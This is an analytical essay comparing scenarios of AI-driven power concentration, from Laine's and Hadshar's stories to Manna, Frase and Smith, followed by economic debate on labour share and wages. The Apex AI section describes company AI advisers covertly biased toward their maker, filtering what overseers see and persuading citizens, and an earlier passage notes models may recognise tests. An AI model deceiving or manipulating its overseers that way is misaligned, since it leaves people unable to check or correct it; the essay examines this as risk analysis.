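Laine explains how the public loses its leverage much more clearly than how it loses the vote. Machines make up the army and the economy, so people can't exert pressure by withholding their labour. But Laine describes no American election after 2032 and doesn't explain why voters never claim a much larger share of the robots' output.

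### The same robots under different governments

By 2040 almost all Americans are reasonably well off, and doctors can cure any disease. Some are trillionaires who have tens of millions of robots and can build a city in a day. Hardly anyone moves up in society any more. Many ambitious people settle for simulated achievement in virtual reality games.

In 2034 the Chinese Communist Party tells people to "eat bitterness", meaning to accept that living standards will stay at around $37,000 a head for a while as the state puts its resources into robots. North Korea's government, which has no use for most of its people, then lets a large part of the population starve and forcibly sterilises the rest. It spares only about 10,000 senior officials, who continue to preside over an AI economy and a robot army. Some people in the scenario suspect that China allowed this as a trial run.

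After that, and a power struggle, China's ruling party pledges that there will always be at least one billion Han Chinese, living in families, free to have children and able to consume about what $40,000 a year would buy in a rich country in 2025. The party keeps strict control of ideology, culture and strategy for ever, and nobody outside it can enforce the pledge. China now has about 1.4 billion people, so the pledge would let the population fall by more than a quarter. It also covers only the Han majority. Xinjiang, home to most of China's Uyghurs, appears near the end of the scenario in a list of regions where machines operate with no human involvement.

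The EU regulates AI heavily, so it gets robots a few years late and has little influence in the world. Every interest group there defends its own privileges and opposes a basic income for everyone. By 2036 almost everybody lives on state payments from a patronage network too complicated to understand without AI. The payments are just enough to get by on, and in exchange people take part in elaborate rituals and bureaucracies. A patronage network probably gives officials more control than a basic income would, because they can stop one person's payment without affecting anyone else's.

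Poorer countries do worst. They lose their service exports, then their manufacturing, as rich countries raise tariffs and robots abroad make everything more cheaply. The elite and the state get nearly all the cheap robots, so most citizens don't benefit. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and close almost all trade. Elsewhere, some rulers feed their people and watch them constantly, and the cruellest torture and kill them for amusement. Drones and surveillance have removed the risk of revolt, so the main limit on these rulers is what the United States and China will tolerate. The United States topples several, and China presses several others to step down.

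None of these governments needs its people, yet they treat them very differently. People lose a protection when their government stops needing them, but how they are treated then depends a lot on what their rulers believe and whether a stronger country objects. The story therefore doesn't support a simple rule that states abandon anyone they can't use.

### Do the robot numbers add up?

Laine measures robot labour in human-worker-equivalents, the number of people needed to do the same work. A humanoid robot counts as about two people because it can work longer hours.

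| Year | Shipped during the year | Total at work | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 80 million | | |
| 2034 | 240 million | | |
| 2035 | 1.1 billion | 1 billion | |
| 2036 | | 3 billion | 3 |
| 2037 | | 15 billion | 5 |
| 2038 | | 90 billion | 6 |
| 2039 | | 600 billion | 6.7 |
| 2040 | | 4.5 trillion | 7.5 |

Shipments from 2033 to 2035 add up to about 1.4 billion, but the total given for 2035 is only about 1 billion, less than that year's shipments alone. The total may describe the middle of the year, since the 320 million from 2033 and 2034 plus half of the 2035 shipments would make 870 million. Laine doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect the plot.

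The growth after 2035 matters more. Robot labour increases 4,500-fold in five years, doubling about every five months, and by 2040 there are roughly 500 machine workers for every person alive. This is very fast even compared with other forecasts of an AI-run economy. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot factories built with current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. At that rate, the scenario's 1 billion worker-equivalents in 2035 would become 32 billion by 2040, but the scenario has about 140 times as many.

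Better technology could close some of that gap. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a later stage in which extremely small machines do the building, and Laine's robots gain some nanotechnology from about 2034. But a shortage of resources slows his robots in 2036, and he says little about why growth then speeds up every year until 2040.

### Living on one per cent

Laine suggests that governments in 2040 would find it hard to spend more than 1% of their resources on people. That share might still keep people out of poverty if the economy had grown enough. If the world economy were a thousand times larger, for example, 1% of it would be ten times everything the world produces today. World income is now roughly $100 trillion a year, so ten times that, shared equally among 8 billion people, would be $125,000 each a year.

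However, the scenario's thousandfold growth is only in manufacturing, which makes up about 15% of the world economy. If everything else stayed the same size, the whole economy would be about 150 times larger, and 1% of it would be around $19,000 a person. Governments also control only part of an economy. If they controlled a third, 1% of their resources would be about $6,000 a person, or half of today's average income. These figures also assume an equal share for everyone, which is optimistic because the United States and China would own most of the robots.

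Laine expects that, within a few years of 2040, there will be enough wealth for people everywhere to live in material comfort. That is possible on his figures, but it depends on how much the rest of the economy grows, and he doesn't give a number for that. Even an income of $125,000 a year would leave people without bargaining power.

### What the story takes for granted

In the story, AI does what its owners intend. By 2027 Anthropic knows how to train a model that will accept changes to its goals, and the fear of AI turning on people mostly fades. One commenter doubted this. AI models may recognize when somebody is testing them, so a method that produces good test results could still fail in the real world. If it failed, the elite might lose control along with everyone else.

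Laine also assumes that several companies stay competitive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and China's DeepSeek all have strong models, and up to 2027 free models are never more than a year behind. If one company had pulled far ahead, the story could easily have become one about a sudden seizure of power.

Readers argued most about speed. After about 2028, the AI in Laine's scenario excels at any task with a quick, clear test of success, but it still needs people for long projects with vaguer goals, and robots are slow to build and train. One reader thought AI progress seemed to "mysteriously decelerate around 2030". This reader expected superintelligence within a year of the point the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028, followed a year or two later by a robot economy that could grow as fast as grass, which can double in a week or less.

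Laine replied that progress in the story doesn't slow down. AI systems go on improving AI at unprecedented speed, though they sometimes have to wait for expensive experiments. People don't notice the improvement because by then hardly anything else is held back by a lack of intelligence. Another reader thought a real slowdown was plausible because companies can't keep scaling up so fast beyond 2030. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* puts the current rate of scaling at about five times a year and expects it to slow within two years. Progress might continue even if scaling slows, since AI might find better methods that need less computing power.

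The robot bottleneck is also open to doubt. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that robot labour will be cheap, because a humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car and machines won't always need hands to do work designed for people. In Laine's scenario, robots do become as cheap as a car, but a lack of practice data holds them back at first, and a shortage of energy, land and raw materials does so later. Cheap parts would therefore remove only some of the delay.

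Specialists disagree widely about the dates. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that can sustain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty. Laine's timeline is close to Cotra's.

The speed of change also affects the politics. In Laine's scenario, the elite becomes entrenched through years of hiring freezes, elections and lobbying for licences. If robots spread like grass by 2030, there would be no time for most of that, and whoever owned the first robots might be beyond anyone's control.

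### Why don't the companies take over?

Another reader thought that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would replace the American government by 2040, because they would control the robots and therefore the use of force. The reader thought the government would react too late because it is losing competence and has too many people who can block a decision. Persuasive AI could then convince the public that the companies were the more legitimate rulers.

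Laine answered that politicians, for all their flaws, are good at recognising serious threats to their power. There is also only one government, while the companies have to compete with each other. By 2026 in the story, the companies already depend on the government for building permits, grid connections and relief from chip tariffs, so they tend to follow its hints.

There is now some evidence for his view. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). The government could overrule an AI company that year, but it might find this harder in 2035 if the company also ran the army's robots. Laine pointed out that his story doesn't mention companies in the mid and late 2030s, so it never shows whether the government or the companies prevail.

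The same reader hoped that Anthropic would protect people who had lost their economic value, because of its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Laine thought political elites' view of themselves mattered far more. American leaders like to think they love freedom, and Chinese leaders think of themselves as civilised people continuing a great civilisation. His example was Britain in the 1700s, from Christopher Brown's book *Moral Capital*. By Laine's account of the book, the early opponents of slavery cared less about the welfare of slaves than about how slavery insulted Britain's idea of itself as a uniquely free country.

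An elite's self-image may therefore restrain it even when the people under its power can't, which would help to explain the Chinese pledge. But this protection is unreliable. Britain traded slaves for generations while priding itself on its freedom, and in Laine's scenario the American elite is losing its sense of duty by the late 2030s.

### The first two years

The story begins in 2025, so its first two years are almost over. Laine was right that AI would write code with little trouble by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes coding agents rising and quickly taking over early that year. Laine was also right that AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's and Google's models reached gold-medal scores there in 2025.

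Laine was too cautious about how well AI would handle longer tasks. In his scenario, the best public model of late 2026 is still unreliable at them, and most AI agents follow preset steps. Real agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some humanoid robots also started work earlier than Laine expected. In his scenario, they get their first important jobs in the late 2020s, in places such as Amazon warehouses and rich people's homes. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* reports that humanoid robots are already in Amazon's warehouses and that the company 1X is testing one for household chores, though this is still a very long way from 40 million robots a year.

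In Laine's scenario, the Democrats turn towards economic populism and hostility to AI by 2028. In reality, the argument began earlier. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), from Sen. Sanders's office, says that corporate profits have risen by more than 370% since 1973 while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. It also predicts that AI will change the relationship between workers and employers.

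It is harder to tell whether Laine was right about hiring, where the loss of power begins in his scenario. Studies of young people's jobs have given mixed results so far. In an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil writes that forecasts also diverge sharply, partly because nobody knows how quickly companies will adopt AI or how well it can replace people. The scenario's compulsory office jobs and robot licences don't arrive until 2028 or later, so Laine's good record on software is only weak evidence for his political predictions.

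## How do other stories of slow entrenchment differ?

In Laine's scenario, power shifts over about fifteen years, mostly in public view. Hadshar's story about the fictional company Apex AI, part of her overview for 80,000 Hours, takes six years and happens largely inside a secret committee. A second sketch of hers has no secret committee and hardly any drama. A novel and a few essays had set out most of their basic argument by 2014.

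### Apex AI

The story begins in 2029, when Apex, an American company, builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research. This sets off an intelligence explosion, and competitors, some of them in China, begin their own within months. The American government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development into one classified programme, Project Fortress, run by a council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the council's nine seats, and it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

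By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about which AI the armed forces buy, where to invest in infrastructure and how to redistribute income. Only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the most advanced systems, and most citizens have weaker consumer versions.

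The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, which would together control 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models predict that stopping the merger would let China overtake the US and would wreck the economy, and the proposal is quietly dropped. But the council's AI all runs on Apex's technology and subtly favours Apex, in ways that less advanced AI can't detect. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers about the merger, most of which were built by Apex or Paradox, hear persuasive arguments that it is good for the country.

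By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The two companies' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. News and social media pass through systems the companies control, so it is nearly impossible to get an unbiased picture of events. The executives could seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but "they don't need to".

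According to Hadshar's overview, no country today earns more than a quarter of world income. If the United States began with about a quarter and tripled its output while other countries didn't grow, it would earn half. Hadshar thinks a country with roughly that share might be able to outgrow all the others for good.

The concentration of AI computing capacity makes the merger more plausible. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's capacity. But the three compete with each other, and a president facing three companies with different interests is in a very different position from one facing a single company.

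Apex's story has elements of both gradual entrenchment and sudden seizure. The government depends on taxes from AI companies and gives their executives seats on a council, which fits gradual entrenchment. But the hidden bias in the council's AI is much closer to the secret loyalties in the coup literature. Hadshar doesn't say how the bias got there. If an Apex executive ordered it, the company has deceived the government and taken power by fraud, though without military force. If it arose unintentionally because Apex rewarded its models for answers its own managers liked, nobody has seized power. The council is in much the same position either way, because it relies on advice it can't check.

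The weakest step is probably the president's retreat. Presidents often ignore economic forecasts, and this one could have asked economists outside the council for a second opinion. Hadshar answers that outsiders have worse AI and that most people are already committed to beating China. That might be enough, but only if nobody in government insisted on a second supplier in 2029.

### Elections over handouts

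In Hadshar's other sketch, from an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, parties use technology companies' AI to choose candidates, elections become contests over handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, and the oligarchs also influence what people know and believe.

She also described how a country might get there. Some AI companies, chip suppliers and governments pull ahead of everyone else. She compared their AI systems to extra staff, as if some companies had grown to ten or a hundred times their size while others stayed the same. These organisations then compete, mostly without robot armies. They turn the public against an opponent, or give the opponent something it wants in return for being left alone. The same thing can happen inside each organisation, as layoffs leave a few people in charge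 of a huge AI workforce.

This version needs much less to go wrong than the Apex story. It doesn't require a single company to win or a massive intelligence explosion, although Hadshar expects large gaps between the best AI and the rest. In an interview with Qureshi, she doubted that checks and balances would carry over to AI, because they evolved over centuries to work at human speed.

The sketch is also harder to test, because it has no dates and no event that somebody could have prevented. If candidates really competed over handouts, one of them could offer voters a large share of the AI companies themselves. The sketch relies on control over nominations to prevent that, but American parties choose most of their candidates in primaries, so the companies would have to influence millions of primary voters as well as a few party officials.

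Hadshar thinks a comfortable life on handouts would still be much worse than a future with proper representation for people. She also takes the possibility of mass starvation seriously. She points out that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them fairly little.

### Before the current wave of AI

In Marshall Brain's science fiction novel *Manna* (2003), the rich leave elections in place but control who gets on the ballot. The novel is set in an America where software takes over management before robots take over work.

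In Brain's account, Manna is a program that manages fast-food workers through headsets, telling them what to do every second of the day and timing them as they do it. It spreads until it manages about half of American workers. The systems share performance records, so anyone who loses one job for lateness will struggle to find another. Wages drop to the legal minimum because workers must accept that or earn nothing.

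At this point the economy still needs tens of millions of people, but they have lost their leverage because each of them is easy to replace and every employer can see the same records. This suggests that AI could weaken workers well before it can do their jobs. Most of the newer stories leave out this possibility because they start with companies that stop hiring.

In Brain's story, a chip company starts selling an $8,000 vision module that lets robots see, and shops, restaurants and building sites replace their staff with robots as fast as they can. The government then moves unemployed people into windowless dormitories, with a room of 5 feet by 10 feet each. A building holds 76,800 people at first, and twice as many after the government adds bunk beds. The food is acceptable, and polite robots turn back anyone who walks too far. The rich control the government, the army and the robot police,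 and cameras and microphones pick up any talk of protest before it becomes a riot.

The narrator gets out because his father once bought him two shares in a company that was building an automated society in Australia. A billion people had paid $1,000 each for a share, raising a trillion dollars. Brain has the founder spend about $600 billion on all the land, mines and factories they need, and every resident gets an equal claim on what the robots make. The ending is happy, but nothing the narrator does brings it about. He escapes only because someone in his family owned the right capital before it was too late, and Drago and Laine's most fortunate people owe their position to much the same kind of luck. The Australian society also logs everybody's movements. Brain presents this as a way to prevent crime, but it would be very useful to anyone who wanted to control the place.

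Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, wrote more about what an elite would do after automation than about how automation would arrive. His essay *Four Futures* (2011) assumes that machines do all the work and describes four possible societies, which differ in whether resources are plentiful and whether an elite controls them.

Frase calls one of these rentism. Machines can make almost anything, but the elite owns the designs, so a person who wants a cup of tea has to pay whoever owns the pattern for tea. The owners need customers with money, but there are few jobs left. Some people still work as designers, salespeople, lawyers or guards, though machines could take over much of that work too. The owners as a group would benefit if the state gave people money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. Frase therefore expects rentism to be unstable and to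 last only as long as most people accept it. Like rentism, the robot licences in Laine's scenario depend on the law.

The other society, exterminism, is what Frase expects if resources are scarce. Owners and workers have always had conflicting interests, but owners needed workers to run the factories. Once they don't, a large, poor population is only a danger to them. They can pay people off, retreat behind walls or, in the worst case, kill them. This argument is very close to the intelligence curse, which came fourteen years later. Frase expanded the essay into a book in 2016. In a line from it that the New Statesman quotes, he writes that who gains from automation depends on who owns the robots.

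The economics writer Noah Smith added an argument about force in a March 2014 blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*. The news site Quartz ran a version called *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. Medieval armies relied on noblemen who had trained all their lives to shoot from horseback. Once guns arrived, a farmer with two weeks' training could kill one of them, and from then on rulers needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight for them. Smith argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win people over.

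Smith predicted that this would end on the day robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry. He imagined the rich living in gated communities while robots guarded the farms and mines against everybody else. He argued that a basic income wouldn't protect people, because the state would have to tax the rich to pay for it, and the rich would have the robots. He compared such a country to Saudi Arabia and asked whether it would suffer the same resource curse, more than a decade before Drago named the intelligence curse.

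Smith was more cautious about the history than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that guns might have freed ordinary people, but so might the printing press, capitalism or sailing ships. He also said little about how rich individuals would come to own armies when governments usually oppose private ones.

In November 2025 Smith called the prediction "utterly vindicated" in *The future of war is the future of society*. An analyst he quotes reports that drones cause most of the daily casualties in Ukraine. This is good evidence for his claim about weapons but not yet for his claim about politics, because people were still flying the drones, and Smith noted that a shortage of skilled operators limited how many an army could use. By then he also worried less about rich individuals and more about whether countries like the United States could reorganise quickly enough to compete with China, which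 had mastered every part of the drone supply chain.

By 2014, writers had already described an elite that neither needs nor fears the public. The newer stories mainly add the steps that lead there, such as a government's growing dependence on taxes from AI companies, or AI advisers that affect what voters want. Brain, Frase and Smith all expected misery under an elite, whereas most Americans live well in Laine's scenario and Hadshar's election sketch. That makes the newer stories more plausible for a rich democracy, because people who are getting richer have less reason to rebel.

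### Stories from 2026

Some recent versions don't require mass unemployment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, includes an imagined case in which people leave more and more decisions to AI tools owned by the two biggest AI companies. People gradually get worse at thinking critically, and the companies' owners gain influence that nobody meant to give them. This could happen even if AI were cheap and anybody could use it, so giving people access wouldn't necessarily prevent it. *Governing Transformative AI* describes an economic equivalent, in which a developer makes its AI widely available but keeps almost all of the profit.

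Other gradual stories have no elite. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, discusses one by Kasirzadeh in which many less severe harms build up. AI manipulates people, surveillance spreads, trust erodes, the economy becomes unstable and people lose rights. This scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment, since it doesn't depend on a small group coming out ahead.

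The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is more systematic, with five scenarios and two endings for each. The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and in whether one organisation dominates or several compete. Separating the two is useful because the Apex story, which is both fast and centralised, can suggest that speed and centralisation always go together.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* (2026), uses a simulation instead of a story. Its author thinks the world is more likely than not heading for stable autocracy, and finds that under the main assumptions the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author also lists specific ways they expect to be wrong. The 2027 date depends on assumptions about how quickly AI displaces workers and how society reacts. It seems much too precise, since the evidence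 on hiring is still mixed.

Few of the other writers try to say when it would be too late. Smith is the clearest, because he ties it to the relative cost of robots and soldiers. In most of the stories, readers have to guess from when the last obvious means of resistance disappears. That guess may be too pessimistic where other countries remain strong. Brain's narrator is rescued by people from abroad, and in Laine's scenario the United States and China remove some of the worst rulers elsewhere.

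| Story | Who holds power | Do elections continue? | How ordinary people live | How fast AI advances | When it becomes too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Governments and owners of AI capital | Left open; escape probably requires democracy | Comfortable but stuck at best, extinct at worst | Gradually, with robots lagging behind | Not stated; probably when states need people for neither money nor force |
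| *A History of the Future* | Politicians, billionaires and advisers in America; the Communist Party in China | In America, until at least 2032 | Well in America, terribly in some poor countries | Quickly in software, later in robots | Not stated; probably the mid-2030s, when robots can fight and do most manual work |
| Apex AI | Executives of two companies, through a government council | Not described | Unemployment rises; little else described | Intelligence explosion from 2029 | Not stated; probably after the president fails to block the merger |
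| Hadshar's election sketch | A few oligarchs | Yes, as contests over handouts | Without jobs but increasingly rich | Faster and faster | Not stated |
| Brain's *Manna* | The rich | Yes, but the rich control the ballot | Fed and confined in dormitories | Slowly, then suddenly once robots can see | Not stated; probably when robots take over policing |
| *Four Futures*: rentism | Owners of designs | Not described | Short of work and paying fees for everything | Full automation assumed | Never, if people stop accepting the system |
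| *Four Futures*: exterminism | A rich minority | Not described | Shut out, and possibly killed | Full automation assumed | Not stated; at the latest, when the killing starts |
| Smith's robot lords | Rich owners of robot armies | Not described | Close to starvation | Autonomous drones within a couple of decades | When robot armies become cheaper than infantry |

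## Would the owners of AI capital pull away from everyone else for good?

Most of these stories assume that whoever owns the machines keeps getting richer and that nobody else catches up. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once AI and robots can replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily.

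The conclusion that the owners of AI capital would pull away for good combines three claims that people often treat as one: that the labour share will fall, so that most income goes to owners of capital; that some owners will pull far ahead of others; and that the resulting inequality will be permanent. Each could be true without the others. For example, if everybody owned an equal stake in the robots, the labour share could fall to zero without making anyone poorer than their neighbours.

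### Why piling up capital used to help workers

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns on it, until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortune. Trammell and Patel take the standard view among economists, that Piketty was wrong about the past. On this view, as capital piled up, each extra piece earned less, just as a third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, and workers became more valuable.

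How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can take the place of labour. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. A standard formula connects it to capital's share of income:

capital's share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The number a sets capital's share at the starting point, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). Suppose a is 0.4 and an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, so capital's share is 40%. Capital per worker then rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and capital's share falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 6%. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and the share rises to about 1.26 / (1.26 + 0.6), or 68%.

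The same model gives total output, and therefore what each side earns:

| | At the start | Ten times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | Ten times the capital, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.48 |
| Capital's share | 40% | 6% | 68% |
| Income of capital owners | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 |
| Wages | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.12 |

At the low elasticity, the owners end up with ten times as much capital but only a quarter of their old income. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until water is almost free. At the high elasticity, the owners' income rises nearly sixfold and wages rise by 86%, even though labour's share of income falls from 60% to 32%.

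There is good evidence that the elasticity was low in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that if machines could have multiplied without workers, growth would have kept speeding up, but the richest economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries. Piketty's main evidence against a low elasticity was that Britain and France had unusually little capital in the mid-20th century, yet capital's share of income fell instead of rising. Governments regulated capital heavily in those years, which might explain the fall.

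Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once robots can operate the extra machines, but they don't say when that will happen. Their prediction depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, so past estimates can't confirm it or rule it out.

### Rising is not the same as reaching 100%

Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied within two weeks in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but objects to the further conclusion that labour's share will fall to zero. Under the formula, even at an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 800-fold to bring capital's share to 95%, and about 22,000-fold to bring it to 99%.

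Capital will grow that much only if investing in it stays worthwhile. Albrecht reasons that a machine has to earn enough to cover its yearly loss of value, plus the return savers require to wait for their money. Fast progress makes last year's hardware obsolete, so the loss of value could be large. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the next machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist. Accumulation stops once a shortage of land, or of useful work for more machines, pushes the return below that. Capital's share of income might then settle at 70% or 80%.

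This is a good but incomplete objection to "approximately everything". The 33% is a percentage of the machine's price, and the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper for the work they do, so the amount a machine must earn per task keeps falling. An economy in which owners receive 80% of all income would also still be very different from today's, in which workers receive more than half.

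The day after Albrecht's post, Trammell and Patel defined "full automation" in a note added to their essay. They mean that machines could make every product or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. They accept that wages might be very high. But they assume the abundance that Albrecht wanted them to justify, and the note doesn't cover his intermediate case, in which capital's share rises a lot and then stops rising.

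### Would people pay for other people?

The labour share could also hold up because customers prefer some work to be done by people. Machines might make cars, food and medicine almost free, leaving people to spend most of their money on concerts, teachers and sympathetic doctors. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could in theory push the labour share towards 100%. Machine-made goods would become so plentiful that extra ones would add almost nothing to people's wellbeing, while the number of people available to work stayed the same.

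A little experimental evidence supports such a preference. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described a study in which people offered real money for an art print, and offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human print but the same for the AI one. Imas suggests they had been paying for a connection with the artist. He also thinks the relevant jobs are much more ordinary than art. For example, a doctor whose paperwork and diagnosis are automated might still earn a living by delivering the news in person.

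Trammell doubts that this will be enough. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people will eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want and will spend everything else on singers. They would have been wrong, because people invented cars and smartphones. He also gives the example of Coca-Cola. Only one company can make it, but the original version fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as other companies invented alternatives. AI would be very good at inventing alternatives. An evening at a human concert also takes time that people could spend on machine-made entertainment, which might be far better.

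These are analogies, and Trammell told Patel that he expects the labour share to fall but that it could go either way. Imas complained that economists have hardly any data on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person involved in a service. Collecting that data seems more useful than producing another theoretical estimate of the labour share in the distant future.

### What happens to wages?

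Wages could rise or fall while workers' share of income shrinks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats every job as a bundle of small tasks and ranks the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. As it rises, workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment pushes wages up by supplying more machines for each worker. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or investment moves faster.

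They simulated four cases:

- If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks go. Output ends up growing by 18% a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

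Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model and assign its owners 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow case.

A "collapse" here means that a worker earns no more than the equivalent amount of capital, but it is less clear how little that would be. Trammell argues in the post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that Korinek and Suh's low figure depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant as machines become better substitutes for people, and says he confirmed this with Korinek. In the simplest model of perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where each unit of capital (K) produces A and each worker (L) produces B. A worker still earns B, however many robots there are. This also counts against Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution makes labour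 worthless whatever the amount of capital. In this model, the labour share approaches zero only as the machines multiply.

Trammell compares a wave of robots to a rise in population, which needn't reduce wages if the supply of tools and buildings grows too. He thinks wages could still fall if robots crowded people out of scarce land and resources, or if investors stopped making tools for people because machines that work alone earn higher returns. He considers the crowding effect weak at present, since the owners of natural resources receive only a small share of income.

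Newer models mostly agree that wages and the labour share should be analysed separately. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that for any given amount of capital per worker, a particular labour share maximises wages. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing labour's share. Using data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, they conclude that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but wages can keep rising until the elasticity reaches a higher threshold.

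*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is gloomier. In its model, growth eventually comes from adding computers, a worker earns what it would cost to do the same work by computer, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's estimate that the economy could one day have 10^54 operations a second of computing power, compared with around 10^18 for all human brains. The figure for brains seems low, since some estimates for a single brain are not far below it, but even multiplying it by eight billion would leave it far short of 10^54.

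*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, so that at least one essential kind of physical work can never be automated. Workers then keep a fixed share of income, equal to the weight of physical work in production. That is a strong assumption when companies are spending so much on robots. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how wages might stagnate in the long run even if human work is scarce. As other things get cheaper, the economy does more of the work that only people can do, and AI learns from the data this work produces.

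The problem of power remains even in the optimistic models. In the formula's 800-fold case, with an elasticity of 2, wages rise twelvefold, so a worker who earned $50,000 now earns $600,000. The owners' income rises about 340-fold. Nobody in that economy is poor, but the owners outbid the workers for anything both groups want, including political influence.

### How owners pull away from other owners

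Suppose two families each have $1 million invested at 10% a year and no other income. One reinvests 80% of its return and the other reinvests 20%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 2% a year. After 50 years the thrifty family has about $47 million, roughly 17 times the other's $2.7 million. The thrifty family spends less than the other for the first 24 years, but after that it spends more every year and the wealth gap still widens.

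The gap depends heavily on the rate of return. At 2% a year, the same saving habits would produce less than a twofold gap after 50 years. The old correction mattered so much because, if returns fall as capital accumulates, differences in saving matter less, and a family with few savings can still earn a good wage. In Trammell and Patel's scenario, robots stay useful as they multiply, so returns can stay high, and a family with few savings has no wages to fall back on.

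A few extremely thrifty people might be enough to create a permanent divide. Trammell told Patel that a person who never tires of accumulating wealth will save more than others and end up with most of it, and that such people already exist. Imas answered that most rich people accumulate partly to win admiration, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. He added that the rich would have more reason to spend if investments became less profitable. Both men could be right, since a few billionaires could reinvest everything even if most gave their money away.

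Income and wealth in the United States are already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, and everybody's wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect American income inequality to rise above 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or running AI.

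### Are the best investments closed to ordinary savers?

Trammell and Patel also think the rich will earn higher returns. New companies grow fastest while they are private, when usually only founders, early staff and large investors can own shares. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and ideas, which outsiders find hard to assess and companies may not want to describe in public. If a handful of people held nearly all wealth, companies would have even less reason to sell shares to everyone else.

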